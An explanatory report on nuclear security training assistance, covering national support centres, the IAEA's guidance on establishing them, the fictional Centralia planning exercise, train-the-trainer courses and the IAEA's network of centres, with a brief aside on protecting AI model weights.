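# Nuclear Security Support Centres and Centres of Excellence as Training Assistance

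## What nuclear security training is and who provides it

Nuclear security training prepares people to protect nuclear and other radioactive material from theft, sabotage and other deliberate unauthorized acts. Trainees include reactor guards, officials who license hospital radiation sources and customs officers who screen lorries at borders. Governments have offered such courses for decades, but dedicated national centres became common only after 2010, when heads of government met in Washington for the first of four Nuclear Security Summits and several promised to build centres. Franca Padoani, of Italy's national agency for new technologies and energy, says the summits played a key role in developing the "human dimension" of nuclear security, which covers qualified staff, international cooperation, networks and a strong security culture. Foreign governments paid for some of the centres,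 and many now belong to a network that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) coordinates.

### Security, safety and safeguards

The IAEA's top-level security guidance document, *Objective and Essential Elements of a State's Nuclear Security Regime*, defines nuclear security as preventing, detecting and responding to criminal or intentional unauthorized acts that involve radioactive material or the places and activities that use it. Intent distinguishes these acts from the accidents that nuclear safety deals with, such as a failed pump or a misread gauge. According to the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety and Security* (2023), both fields aim to protect people, property and the environment from radiation. They often rely on the same physical protection, such as a thick wall.

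Nuclear safety and security can conflict. A fire officer wants a door that opens easily from the inside, while a security manager would rather keep it locked. The IAEA therefore asks states to plan safety and security together, so that neither weakens the other. The two fields also use some terms differently, which can confuse trainees who move between them. In IAEA safety standards, "detection" may mean that an instrument has registered radiation, whereas in the security guidance it means that somebody has noticed a security event, such as a cut fence, even if no radiation is involved.

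Safeguards are separate from nuclear security and scrutinize the government itself. IAEA inspectors verify that a state has not diverted nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons. In November 2025, for example, the IAEA Director General told the agency's Board of Governors that inspectors had returned to Iran and had carried out inspections and checked design information at many of the facilities unaffected by the military attacks in June.

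No comparable inspectorate checks a country's guards. A state may invite foreign experts to review its physical protection, and the IAEA completed five such missions in the year to June 2025, according to its *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025). States must follow the physical protection treaties they join, but the IAEA's security guidance is not binding. Much of the improvement in nuclear security therefore depends on persuasion and help, and training is one of the most common forms of help.

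### The people it depends on

A security system for nuclear material needs at least seven kinds of worker:

- Guards patrol the site and control who enters.
- Alarm operators watch the screens in a control room and decide whether an alarm means a fox or an intruder.
- Material accountants compare the recorded stock of nuclear material with what they measure, so that a shortfall shows up.
- Regulators set security requirements and inspect licence holders against them.
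- Customs officers screen cargo for radiation and check it against the shipping papers.
- Police officers search for missing material and investigate whoever took it.
- Technicians calibrate and repair the detectors, cameras and sensors.

Teaching a job requires breaking it down further. The World Institute for Nuclear Security (WINS), an independent non-governmental organisation in Vienna, treats "guard and patrol duties" as a single competency with several levels. Each level has indicators, which describe specifically what a competent guard does. A trainer can observe these actions much more easily than whether a guard "understands security".

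People who need nuclear security training work for different employers. Guards, alarm operators and accountants usually work for the licence holder or its contractors. The IAEA wants national law to give the licence holder, whether a power company or a hospital, prime responsibility for the material's security. Regulators, customs officers and police belong to competent authorities, which are government bodies with assigned nuclear security duties. A course for one group does not train the other, although a theft would quickly involve both. The IAEA's *Building Capacity for Nuclear Security* includes collective training among its methods, in which regulators and front-line officers learn each other's rules and procedures together.

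A person trained to protect nuclear material could also steal it. The IAEA defines an insider as a person with authorized access who could commit or assist a malicious act, and it asks organisations to take measures that make such acts less likely. A course on how intruders defeat an alarm system would teach those methods to any potential insider in the class, so providers have to consider whom they admit as well as what they teach.

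### Why other states pay

Responsibility for nuclear security within a state rests entirely with that state. The IAEA says this in most of its security documents, and it assists only on request. But foreign donors pay for much of the training, partly through the Nuclear Security Fund, to which IAEA members contribute voluntarily, and partly through direct grants. Norway, for instance, finances a WINS project on cooperation in West Africa, for which WINS staff met officials and others in Nigeria, Ghana, Togo and Senegal.

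The justification for training assistance is that stolen nuclear material can cross borders, so a country's own guards, however good, do little to protect it from material stolen from a poorly secured store in a neighbouring country. The IAEA says more cautiously that states recognize that security in one country "might depend" on how well other countries run theirs.

States report thefts, losses and other unauthorized events to an IAEA database. It held 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025, of which 730 were thefts or attempted thefts, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). Since 2007 the number of incidents has been around 180 a year. According to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material*, 68 per cent were probably unconnected with trafficking or malicious use and another 24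 per cent were undetermined, which leaves about 8 per cent. In an earlier edition of the IAEA's figures, only 14 per cent of incidents involved nuclear material such as uranium or plutonium. Most of what goes missing is radioactive sources from hospitals and industry.

In December 2013, thieves in Mexico stole a lorry carrying a cobalt source from a hospital to a waste store. Searchers found the source two days later near the town of Hueypoxtla, outside its shielding. WINS has since used the case in a webinar for Southeast Asia to show what can happen when an organisation lacks the right competences. Transport is generally the weak point, accounting for more than half of all reported thefts and, according to Nuclear News, nearly 70 per cent of those in the past decade. Nobody has recovered the material in more than half of the transport thefts.

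None of these totals counts border crossings, and all depend on what states choose to report, so they do not show that material stolen abroad often reaches donor countries. The donors' case rests mainly on the harm a single theft of weapon-usable material could cause, and secondarily on the steady loss of industrial sources, which mostly endangers people nearby. That is a respectable reason to spend money abroad, but it does not by itself favour training over other uses of the money.

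### Training, equipment and removal

Instead of training people, a donor could supply fences and detectors or take the material away. The IAEA does all three. In the year to June 2025, it handled requests to strengthen physical protection at 30 facilities in 12 states. It helped one state remove nine disused high-activity sources and supported the continuing removal of 12 more from six states. It also held 144 training events, and more than 4,000 people completed 6,400 of its online modules.

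The three kinds of help last for different lengths of time. Once a source has left a hospital, nobody has to guard it there again. A new camera helps for as long as a technician maintains it and an operator watches the picture. Training helps only while the trained person stays in the job and remembers what they learned, and then somebody has to train a successor. Removal lasts longest, but a hospital that treats cancer with a radioactive source cannot give it up without a substitute, and a country with a power reactor will need guards for decades.

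The IAEA defines an organisation's capacity as a combination of competence (knowledge, skills and attitude) and capability (resources, authority, procedures and equipment). Training supplies competence. A customs officer who has learned to use a radiation detector can do very little if the border post doesn't have one, as can a regulator who knows how to inspect a facility but has no legal power to enter it.

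Training in the strict sense is an organized activity that helps people acquire and keep specific skills. Education is broader and happens in universities and colleges. Awareness raising has a more limited aim, such as teaching scrap dealers to recognise and report suspicious containers. Exercises test whether plans, equipment and trained people work together, so they also reveal gaps in earlier training.

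Courses take several forms. Some combine classroom teaching with hands-on practice, for example in a mock-up of a port or an inspection station. On-the-job training pairs a new inspector with an experienced one, which suits skills that depend on sensing when something looks wrong. Online modules cost less and disrupt work less, though the IAEA warns that they don't suit some topics. In a train-the-trainer course, one person learns the subject and how to teach it, then trains colleagues at home. WINS ran one in South Africa in October 2025 with Canadian support. The method appeals to donors because paying for one place may get dozens of people trained, if the new trainer goes home and teaches.

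### Who provides it

Several kinds of institution offer these courses, and the table gives one example of each.

| Kind of provider | Whom it mainly teaches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| National support centre | Staff of one state's authorities and licence holders | Malaysia's National Nuclear Security Training and Support Centre |
| Bilateral centre of excellence | Staff of the host state, often with visitors from the region | The US–China centre in Beijing |
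| Regional centre | Staff from several states in one region | The European Commission's European Nuclear Security Training Centre, in Karlsruhe and Ispra |
| The IAEA's own site | Staff from any IAEA member state | The Nuclear Security Training and Demonstration Centre at Seibersdorf, Austria |
| University programme | Students, and professionals who return to study | Ibn Tofail University, Morocco |
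| Professional certification | Individuals who study at their own pace | The WINS Academy |

According to the IAEA's *Understanding Nuclear Security Support Centres (NSSCs) in Five Questions*, a national support centre provides technical and scientific support, as well as human resource development, to the organisations responsible for security. The IAEA's own site at Seibersdorf concentrates on training and hosted 46 events for over 700 participants and experts in the year to June 2025.

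Universities work together through the International Nuclear Security Education Network (INSEN), which the IAEA and a group of universities founded in 2010. Members write peer-reviewed textbooks, build computer-based teaching tools and exchange lecturers. About five years after the founding, HSToday's *Enhancing Nuclear Security Through Education And Training* reported that INSEN had 139 member institutions in 50 countries, whose courses served over 2,600 students. By mid-2025 the IAEA counted 214 institutions from 75 member states. Membership is a loose measure of teaching, since members offer anything from single modules to full degrees.

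Certification differs in that the individual holds the result, rather than the employer or the state. A learner at the WINS Academy studies a textbook and online material and then sits an exam. WINS awarded 326 certifications in 2025 and had 1,457 alumni at the end of that year. It also distributed 343 scholarships and sold 96 full courses, so someone other than the student seems to pay much of the cost. The exam can show what a candidate knows, but governments decide whether the certificate counts for anything at work. The IAEA advises them to decide which security competences need this kind of formal verification.

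The categories in the table overlap heavily. The Beijing centre is a centre of excellence that two governments built together, but it is also a Chinese national institution and a member of the IAEA's network of support centres. These labels describe who paid for the building, who owns it now and whom it cooperates with, so one institution can have all three. "Centre of excellence" is the least informative label, since Pakistan also uses it for its own national institution at Chakri, where the IAEA held an international workshop on threat assessment in December 2024. In Kyiv, Tymofii Bibik is both an associate professor at the Igor Sikorsky Kyiv Polytechnic Institute and director of a Nuclear Security Support Centre, according to WINS's annual report. Estimating the world's training capacity by adding up centres, university programmes and network members would therefore count some institutions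 two or three times.

### Model weights

AI developers need to guard their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, often many billions of them. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without bearing the cost of training it, escape the developer's checks on misuse and retrain the model to drop its refusals. Accounting may reveal that plutonium has been stolen, but copying a file leaves the original in place, and nobody can be sure of recovering every copy. A government can impose a legal duty to protect weights, but the duty achieves little unless somebody decides who may read the files, notices unusual transfers and knows how to respond at any hour. This is the work of AI security staff, who protect weights, AI systems and the computers that run them from theft, tampering and misuse. Poorer states have few such staff, and whether a centre modelled on the nuclear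 ones could train more depends first on what it takes to build and run one.

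## How a state decides on, builds and runs a support centre

The main reference for a government considering a support centre is the IAEA's *Establishing and Operating a National Nuclear Security Support Centre* (2020). Officials can use it to decide whether their country needs a centre, what form the centre should take and how to run it. About two thirds of its 70 pages are appendices, mostly worksheets, templates and checklists.

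IAEA staff drafted a first version of the idea in 2007, before the Nuclear Security Summits, and some states set up pilot centres. The IAEA issued a revised text in 2014, *Establishing a National Nuclear Security Support Centre*. Apart from one IAEA official, its listed contributors came from nuclear agencies in Ghana, Malaysia, Morocco and Tanzania, countries that have no nuclear power plants. The IAEA wrote that the pilots had shown such centres to be "an ideal instrument" for maintaining a state's nuclear security, but it gave no results from them.

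The 2014 document soon proved inadequate. Livsic, of the Lithuanian border guard's nuclear security centre, and Haq, of the Pakistan Institute of Engineering and Applied Sciences, explain why in *A New Horizon for the NSSC Network* (2019). The document described only one kind of institution, although centres already took many forms. It was too rigid in some places and too vague in others, and it covered training in detail but equipment and scientific support only briefly. It also gave governments too little help in deciding whether to have a centre or in running an existing one. Members of the IAEA's network of centres wrote case studies of their own institutions, and a team of them then worked with IAEA staff to revise the document.

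The 2020 guide, like the IAEA's security guidance, is not binding. It is also not part of the Nuclear Security Series, in which the agency publishes that guidance.

### Courses, repairs and expert advice

Most support centres put training ahead of their other two functions, equipment support and scientific support. The 2014 text recommended starting with training and adding the other two later, though it allowed states to develop all three at once. The 2020 guide sets no fixed order.

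Centres offer equipment support mainly because of how states buy detectors and cameras. According to the IAEA, suppliers' contracts usually cover repair and calibration only for a limited warranty period. After that, the border service or power plant that owns the equipment has to find its own technician. A radiation monitor that has drifted out of calibration may give no alarm when a source passes it, and the officers on duty may never know. The centre's technicians can inspect and calibrate the equipment, update its software and keep spare parts, or manage a contractor who does this. They can also teach users to do simple maintenance, which reduces what the state pays the manufacturer.

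Testing radiation detectors creates a minor security problem because technicians use check sources, which are small radioactive sources of known strength. The centre needs a licence to hold them, a secure place to store them and a plan for their disposal.

Scientific support deals with problems that existing procedures don't cover. A customs officer at a remote crossing may send a detector's readings to a physicist, who identifies the substance that caused the alarm. If the case looks serious, a mobile team of specialists can travel to the site. A laboratory may then analyse the seized material and preserve it as evidence for a trial, work known as nuclear forensics.

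Research is harder to justify. The IAEA points out that companies already sell equipment for most nuclear security needs, so an extensive national research programme may be unnecessary. A state may need many years of nuclear work before it has measurement problems that nobody else has solved. It is also harder to tell whether research has improved security than whether a repaired detector works.

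### Deciding whether to have one

A government may consider a centre because of plans for a nuclear power plant, wider use of radioactive sources, a new security law, a new threat or a review that finds gaps. The IAEA advises against a quick decision, because the state could commit scarce money and staff to an institution it doesn't need. A head of government who promises a centre at a summit makes the decision before the state has completed the procedure for deciding whether to have one.

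Before the analysis starts, the state should define which organisation is responsible for each security task, usually in law, and have a national body that coordinates those organisations. The IAEA says that without these, a state will find it difficult to judge whether it needs a centre. For example, if the police and customs each assume that the other deals with a seized radioactive source, nobody can tell which of them needs the training.

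The coordinating body then reviews the whole national system for gaps and overlaps. Many states do this through an Integrated Nuclear Security Support Plan (INSSP), a list of needed improvements that a state draws up with the IAEA. The agency has since replaced "Support" with "Sustainability" in the name. The plan covers six areas:

- laws and regulations;
- assessment of threats and risks;
- physical protection of material and facilities;
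- detection of material that has escaped official control;
- response when somebody finds such material;
- keeping all of this effective over time.

Support centres belong mainly to the last area. A state without an INSSP can still carry out the review through its coordinating body, and the IAEA offers a self-assessment questionnaire. The review stays general at this stage, and detailed work follows only if the organisations agree that the gaps are serious enough to consider a centre.

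If they do, one institution takes the lead and identifies the centre's likely users. In a 2014 document, the IAEA suggested asking, for example, where the users are, whether their number is growing and who will pay for the services. It also wanted governments to study the centre's "competitors", meaning anyone else who offers similar training. The term probably comes from a commercial business-plan template in the document's reference list. Studying competitors is useful because, if a neighbouring country already runs a suitable course, paying for places on it may cost much less than developing another.

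Each prospective user next compares its needs with its resources. In the 2020 worksheets, an organisation lists its security duties, courses, instructors, classrooms and equipment, and then the needs it can't meet. On further forms, it records how many people now hold each security job, how many it expects to employ in five years and how many newcomers it must train each year.

Training needs can depend more on staff turnover than on the size of the workforce. Suppose a border service has 600 officers in posts that require radiation training and moves each of them on after three years. It has to train about 200 people a year to keep those posts filled with trained officers. If postings lasted six years, it would need to train only about 100. Lengthening postings might do as much good as building a centre, and at lower cost.

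The main weakness of this step is that the organisations assess themselves. Organisations that report gaps may later receive staff and equipment, so they have a reason to report many. The lead institution compiles the answers, but nobody outside the government has to check them. The IAEA can send experts to help with the analysis if the state asks and the agency has the resources.

If serious gaps remain, the lead institution compares the costs and benefits of several possible forms of centre. The costs should cover the centre's whole life, including construction, salaries, maintenance and later upgrades. Benefits are harder to price. The IAEA accepts that some, such as a stronger security culture, may have no meaningful monetary value, but it still wants officials to consider them. The coordinating body uses the finished feasibility report to decide how to proceed, often after consulting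 more senior officials.

The decision may well be not to build. "Not all States will require an NSSC", as the IAEA puts it in its introductory leaflet, where it makes a centre depend on significant gaps, sufficient resources and support from the organisations involved. In the IAEA's 2020 guide, "no centre" is a reasonable outcome in three situations:

- the analysis finds no significant gaps;
- the gaps are minor and the state can close them in another way;
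- the costs of a centre outweigh its benefits.

If the state decides against building a centre, the feasibility report records why. A country with no reactor and a few radioactive sources in its hospitals might need to train only a dozen people a year. It could send them to a neighbour's centre or add a short course at its police academy. Either would probably serve it better than a new institution with its own director and budget.

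### Three forms of centre

A state that wants a centre can choose among three broad models. It can create a new institution, extend one or more existing ones, or set up what the IAEA calls a virtual centre, which coordinates the work of existing bodies without much new infrastructure.

A new institution has its own staff, buildings and budget, so its managers don't have to borrow classrooms or instructors from organisations with other priorities. It is also the easiest model to get wrong. To avoid waste and long delays, the IAEA calls for costly new infrastructure to have a qualified project manager, firm control of changes and a serious risk analysis. The state must also keep paying for the building even if few people attend the courses.

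Extending an existing institution usually costs less than building a new one. In 2014 the IAEA noted that virtually every state already has training centres for its police, military or customs service. It recommended using these where possible and ideally making nuclear security part of their normal curriculum. Customs recruits would then learn to respond to radiation alarms as part of their normal training, which seems more likely to last than a separate course that depends on a special budget. The drawback is that the host organisation tends to teach what it knows. Livsic and Haq found that some centres mostly teach the protection of nuclear facilities, while others mostly teach police and customs officers to detect radiation. Livsic's centre in Lithuania is part of the State Border Guard Service, which is better suited to teaching detection than facility protection.

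The virtual model is the cheapest to set up, and it suits a country that has enough instructors and equipment spread across several organisations. A cooperation agreement between those organisations can't provide qualified instructors or equipment that none of them has.

Appendix III of the IAEA's 2020 guide contains sample models based on the experience of real centres, and lists each model's parent organisation, advantages and disadvantages. The IAEA warns readers not to treat them as a set of options to choose from, since another state may adopt a similar model without having the same problems. States can easily combine the three models. For example, a government may refurbish a few classrooms at its nuclear regulator and rely on the police and a university for everything else.

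### The fictional Republic of Centralia

*Republic of Centralia Nuclear Security Support Centre Feasibility Report* (Conner, 2023) follows a fictional country through the whole decision on a support centre. Conner wrote it at Los Alamos National Laboratory as an exercise for IAEA workshops. He appears to be the J. Conner listed as one of the IAEA officers responsible for the 2020 guide, so the case shows how the procedure is supposed to work but is not evidence of how it works in a real government.

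Centralia has a nuclear power plant with two reactors, a research reactor and many radioactive sources in hospitals and industry. A criminal syndicate smuggles goods across its borders, and a terrorist group active in the region has threatened on social media to spread radioactive material in cities. The country passed a nuclear security law in 2012, has a coordinating committee and has drawn up an INSSP. It therefore meets the conditions for starting the analysis.

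Eleven organisations take part, and ten of them report needs that they can't meet. The border guards, police, coast guard and customs service all have high turnover because they rotate their staff. Only the regulator, the coast guard and the power plant design courses using the method the IAEA recommends. Classrooms are plentiful. The border guards, police and nuclear energy agency have ten between them, each for 30 people, and the energy agency also has a lecture hall for up to 200. Centralia lacks instructors, money and cooperation between its agencies, and a new training building would only have added more classrooms.

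The committee considers five possible centres:

| Lead organisation | Cost | Benefit | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator alone | Low | Low | Does not train border officers or maintain their detectors |
| Nuclear energy agency alone | Medium to high | Medium | Neglects border officers; may duplicate costly equipment |
| Border guards alone | Low | Low | Offers nothing to the power plant or other licence holders |
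| Regulator, with border guards, police, university and energy agency | Medium | High | Needs close coordination and a new way to share costs |
| Interior ministry, through border guards and police | Medium | Low to medium | Neglects licence holders and scientific support |

The committee chooses the fourth candidate, a centre that the regulator leads and several organisations run together. The choice follows easily from the ratings, but these are only words such as "medium" and "high". Conner doesn't explain how the committee separated the two and gives no amounts of money at this stage. The committee also concludes that a centre could meet the country's needs before it compares any costs. All five candidates are centres, and the committee never compares them with a cheaper alternative such as longer postings, a shared course or a contract for repairs. Workshop participants who copied the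 example closely would therefore practise choosing a centre more than deciding whether to have one.

A second exercise document, *Centralia Nuclear Security Support Centre Strategy Implementation Plan* (Conner, 2023), gives the costs after the decision has been made. It puts the set-up cost at 2.723 million Centralia dollars, of which 0.8 million is for refurbishing rooms and 1.923 million for equipment. Running the centre costs 2.215 million a year: 1.115 million for staff, 0.64 million for training, 0.26 million for equipment support and 0.2 million for scientific support.

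The currency has no exchange rate, so only the proportions are informative, and one experienced author invented even those. At these rates, total running costs would exceed the set-up cost within 15 months. Over ten years, Centralia would spend about 24.9 million, excluding inflation and replacement equipment, and 11 per cent of that would go on setting up the centre. The government hopes the IAEA and other donors will help with equipment. If they paid for all of it, they would cover about 8 per cent of the ten-year total, and Centralia would have to fund the rest through higher licence fees and larger agency budgets.

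Conner also rates six risks by multiplying their impact by their likelihood, each on a scale of one to five. Lack of money scores highest, at ten out of 25, with an impact of five and a likelihood of two. A refusal by donors to pay for equipment scores three. No risk reaches the "high" category, which starts at 11. These ratings look optimistic for a centre that depends on permanent budget increases in several agencies. In 2014 the IAEA had listed late or insufficient budgets, ministerial reshuffles and cuts in foreign funding among the possible problems. The six risks don't include the turnover of trained officers, although four organisations had complained about it in the feasibility report.

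### Building it

Once a state has decided to set up a centre, the organisations involved need to agree in writing who will host it, what it will do and how they will share the costs. The IAEA says some states have found formal memoranda of understanding useful for this. The centre then needs a strategy and a plan for carrying it out, with named managers, a budget and measurable objectives. If detailed planning shows that the chosen model won't work, the organisations can still change it.

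Centralia allows 12 months to analyse its needs in detail and another 12 to refurbish its rooms. Designing and developing the courses takes 24 months, longer than any other task. The centre will probably open on a small scale once the rooms are ready and add courses as the instructors finish them.

A state should analyse its needs before it chooses equipment. According to the IAEA, states have found that starting with a ready-made list of laboratory equipment is neither effective nor sustainable. If a government buys an expensive instrument first, someone must then design a course around it, find a technician to maintain it and pay for its calibration. It is better to start with the task. For example, a course for border officers may need six handheld detectors and the use of a lorry, and the analysis may show that the border guards already have both.

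The temptation is strong because donors can buy equipment in a single budget year, hand it over at a ceremony and count it afterwards, whereas an instructor's salary continues indefinitely. Even Conner's model plan sets an equipment budget, to the nearest thousand Centralia dollars, before the agencies have carried out the nine-month study of which equipment the centre should support. However, Conner calls the equipment list an initial one and has the agencies write specifications based on real needs before they approach donors.

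### From a border officer's job to a course

The IAEA recommends the systematic approach to training, which bases the content of a course on the tasks of a job. For example, a course for border officers would cover what they have to do when a lorry sets off a radiation alarm. The nuclear power industry used the method long before support centres existed. It has five phases: analysis, design, development, implementation and evaluation. The IAEA's 2014 text describes them most fully.

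In the **analysis** phase, training staff and experienced officers list every task in the job. The officer has to stop the lorry, keep bystanders away, measure the cargo again with a handheld detector, compare the result with the shipping papers, and then decide whether to release the lorry or hold it and call an expert. Some harmless goods, such as ceramic tiles, are slightly radioactive and can cause an alarm, so the officer also needs to know about them. For each task, the analysts record the knowledge, skills and attitudes it requires and how well the officer must perform it. They also work out how many officers need the course, which parts belong in a classroom and how many instructors it will take.

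The analysis may show that training isn't the problem. If officers wave lorries through because the monitor gives 50 needless alarms a day, somebody should check its settings first.

During **design**, the staff turn the tasks into objectives that an instructor can test. A terminal objective is something the trainee will be able to do at the end, such as measuring cargo with a handheld detector after an alarm and deciding correctly whether to release it. Enabling objectives are the steps towards it, such as switching on the detector, checking that it works and reading the display. The staff also choose the tests at this stage, before anyone has written a lecture, to discourage instructors from testing whatever they happened to teach.

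During **development**, the centre produces the lesson plans, exercises and trainee handbooks. It also obtains a vehicle, detectors and a suitable check source, and trains the instructors. It can then test the material in a pilot course with a few officers, who may find that the handbook refers to a detector their service doesn't own, or that an exercise planned for 20 minutes takes an hour.

**Implementation** is the teaching. Each officer receives only the training that the job requires and has to meet the standards set during design. The instructor might test this officer by hiding a source in one of three vehicles and watching what the officer does, because a written test would not be enough.

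In the **evaluation** phase, the centre judges the course, whereas the test during implementation judged the officer. The IAEA describes four levels:

1. The officers say what they thought of the course.
2. The centre checks whether they achieved its objectives.
3. Somebody observes whether they use the new skills at the border.
4. The border service finds out whether its own performance has improved, for example whether its officers detect more of the test sources that inspectors send through.

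The first two levels are easy to assess because the officers are still in the room. For the third, the centre needs access to their workplace some months later and their employer's cooperation. The fourth is harder still, because if detection improves in the same year that the border service buys new monitors, nobody can be sure how much of the improvement came from the course. Yet the last two levels are the ones that matter to a government paying for security. Assessing them requires planning from the start and a record of how officers performed before the course.

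The method takes a lot of work, and analysing a job that only five people in the country hold could cost more than training them abroad. The IAEA therefore allows a graded approach, with more effort for jobs that many people hold or where a mistake could do serious harm. It also suggests looking for existing course material before writing new material. The method also depends on managers, who have to release experienced officers for the analysis, often the ones a busy border post can least spare, and allow evaluators into the workplace afterwards.

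### Training the trainers

No donor can teach every border officer in another country, and a centre that relies on visiting lecturers cannot run its courses if they stop coming. The IAEA listed the failure of outside lecturers among the risks to a centre and considered a solid group of national instructors essential to its long-term success. It runs train-the-trainer courses to help create such a group and has a library of teaching material on the main topics. It also recommends written instructions for each lecture so that a new instructor can take over from an old one.

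A train-the-trainer course reaches border officers through the people it trains, and something can go wrong at each step. The employer may nominate someone who is available, speaks English or is being rewarded with a trip, instead of someone who will teach. The participant may learn about detectors without learning how to explain them or run an exercise. After returning home, the new trainer may move to another post under the same rotation rules that create the need for training. A trainer who stays may get no time to teach because the job description hasn't changed. A trainer who practised abroad with a radiation monitor and a full-size mock-up may have only slides at home.

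These losses compound. Suppose, for illustration, that four in five participants master both the subject and the teaching, four in five of those stay in a suitable post, four in five of those receive time to teach, and four in five of those have the equipment they need. Although each proportion is high, only 41 per cent of participants (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) become working trainers, or about eight from a course of 20. A donor who judges the course by its 20 certificates therefore overestimates how many working trainers it produced.

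The content of the training can also suffer. A specialist who has dealt with hundreds of alarms can explain why a load of tiles and a shielded source look different on a detector. A trainer who attended a two-week course may remember the rule but not the reason for it, and the officers they teach may learn only to call an expert whenever the display turns red. This is safe enough when there are few calls, but an expert who gets 50 a day may not be able to handle them all properly.

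A centre can limit some of this damage. The IAEA's worksheets and templates cover the qualifications instructors need, their further training and the assessment of their performance. Before the course, an employer could also promise to keep the new trainer in post for a fixed period and set aside days for teaching. The surest way to check that the knowledge has been passed on is to test whether the officers whom the new trainer has taught can find a hidden source and deal with it properly.

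### Checking the centre's own work

Once a centre opens, it needs to find out whether anyone benefits from it. The IAEA advises centres to collect feedback from their users, track a few performance indicators and assess themselves from time to time. It supplies 48 statements for the self-assessment, on topics ranging from the feasibility study to managing spare parts. Staff compare each statement with what the centre does.

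Most of the statements concern plans, procedures and agreements. A centre can show that it has a strategy, a training management plan and a process for reviewing both, and still produce officers who can't use a detector. A few statements deal with results, such as whether the centre measures if its services have had the desired effect on national security, and whether it uses exercises to test its scientific support. None covers how many former trainees are still in their jobs, though a centre could easily add that indicator by keeping a list of trainees and phoning their employers once a year.

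A centre can also go through the statements with staff from a centre in another country, which the IAEA calls a technical exchange. Visitors who run a similar institution may spot problems that the hosts no longer notice, such as a laboratory with no technician or a course that nobody has revised for years. However, they see only what the hosts are willing to show them, which may not be much in a security institution.

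## The IAEA's network of centres and its own training site

The IAEA coordinates the International Network for Nuclear Security Training and Support Centres (NSSC Network), which helps centre managers find a partner in another country to compare their work with. The IAEA also trains guards, regulators and customs officers itself, and in October 2023 it opened a training site at Seibersdorf, near Vienna. Voluntary contributions pay for much of this work, and donors' conditions limit what the IAEA can offer.

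### Joining the network

IAEA member states set up the network at a meeting in Vienna in February 2012. Any member state can apply to join through official channels, whether or not it has a centre. The IAEA's *Chair's Report on the 2022 Annual Meeting of the International Network* (2022) notes that some members have no plans for a centre and joined to learn from other states.

The network began with 29 countries and had 66 after ten years, according to the IAEA's *International Network for Nuclear Security Training and Support Centres Marks 10 Years* (2022). The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Review 2025* (2025), which covers events in 2024, reports 71 member states and 10 observer organisations. One observer is INTERPOL, the international police organisation, which joined in 2022.

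Some of the 71 members have no working centre, while Thailand has two, one at its Office of Atoms for Peace and the other at Chulalongkorn University. What members call a centre also varies. An official of Brazil's nuclear energy commission said in 2022 that his country's centre concentrated on training and had organised at least 15 events for 500 people since 2013. Fifteen events over that period is fewer than two a year, which a small office could arrange without its own building. The IAEA doesn't publish a count of operating centres alongside the membership total, so the total mainly shows how many governments are interested.

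Joining doesn't involve much scrutiny either. A new member usually presents its nuclear security work at the annual meeting, but this is optional in practice. Botswana joined in 2022 and Zambia in 2023, although neither had a representative at the meeting where it was welcomed.

### Meetings, working groups and regions

The network's annual meeting is open to all IAEA member states. In July 2022, 59 participants from 38 states met in Vienna, and in February 2023, 73 participants from 42 states met in Pattaya, Thailand. Even if all 38 states in Vienna belonged to the network, 28 of its 66 members did not attend.

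A bureau of members' representatives, who serve limited terms, leads the network. Three working groups do most of the work, one on cooperation between centres, one on good practice, and one on information sharing and publicity. Participants choose a group during the annual meeting and help write its plan for the coming year.

The network has difficulty getting its members to carry out the plan at home. According to the IAEA's *Chair's Report on the 2023 Annual Meeting of the International Network* (2023), Beth Kaboro, the network's vice chair and a Kenyan nuclear security official, said that members were active during the meeting but became less active through the year. She suggested that the working groups also meet at other times. This is a common problem for voluntary networks, whose members have full-time jobs elsewhere.

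Members of the network meet in regional groups between annual meetings. The groups cover Africa, Asia, Latin America, Southeast Asia and the Arab states in Asia, and there is also a consortium of Hungary, Lithuania and Ukraine. Neighbouring countries may share a language or a border, so their officers often have similar problems. In the year to June 2025, the IAEA held meetings for the Asian, Southeast Asian, Arab and African groups. Although the network was more than 12 years old, much of the business was still organisational, such as finalising the groups' terms of reference and choosing priorities.

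### What the network cannot do

The IAEA's *International Network for Nuclear Security Training and Support Centres* lists the network's three aims: to strengthen information sharing, identify good practices and help states cooperate. They do not include accrediting, inspecting or funding centres. A government can therefore announce that its centre belongs to an IAEA network even if no outsider has checked the quality of its courses.

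A centre that wants an outside assessment has to seek it elsewhere. Thailand's Office of Atoms for Peace obtained certification under ISO 29993, an international standard for training services, and told other members about the difficulties. Because the standard applies to training of any kind, it covers how an organisation plans and delivers its courses but doesn't test whether a customs officer can find a hidden source.

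New centres get practical help from the IAEA's staff and from other governments. In 2024 the IAEA helped Cuba, Tajikistan and Tanzania establish and operate centres. Tanzania's nuclear agency had contributed to the IAEA's guidance on such centres ten years earlier, which suggests that it can take years to get a centre working properly.

### What members have got from it

The network's most substantial product is probably the 2020 guide to establishing and operating a centre, which members helped to write and then turned into a course. In May 2022, 25 people from 16 African countries attended a pilot workshop in Egypt, where the instructors included Mahmoud Gad of the Egyptian regulator and Aleksejus Livšic of the Lithuanian border guard's centre. Participants worked in groups on a fictional case, starting by analysing the country's staff and training needs.

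The participants in Egypt practised the procedure with instructors who worked at centres themselves. The network trained more instructors in January 2023, and the IAEA held an international workshop on the same subject in Tokai, Japan, in July 2024. The IAEA reported what the participants in Egypt practised, but not what their 16 governments later decided.

The 2023 annual meeting included a visit to the Thai port of Laem Chabang. Participants saw the terminal where customs officers inspect containers, the area for second inspections, the alarm station and a portal monitor that can identify radioactive substances as well as detect them. Both Thai centres support the port's screening programme, and Chulalongkorn University provides training for it. The visit therefore showed members a centre's work from its users' point of view. But it lasted only a morning and had dozens of participants,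 so few can have had time to examine anything closely.

Members can also use several online tools between meetings:

- a calendar of planned courses and meetings, launched in 2016;
- a database of what each centre does or plans to do, launched in 2017;
- a newsletter, launched in 2018;
- a library of lessons learned and case studies, launched in 2020.

The database could be the most useful of these, because a centre that needs help with calibration, for example, can look for one that is good at it. But members rate their own experience and expertise, so a less experienced centre may rate itself above a more experienced one. Members also have to keep the tools up to date. At both the 2022 and 2023 meetings, IAEA staff ran help sessions during the breaks for people who needed to update their entries.

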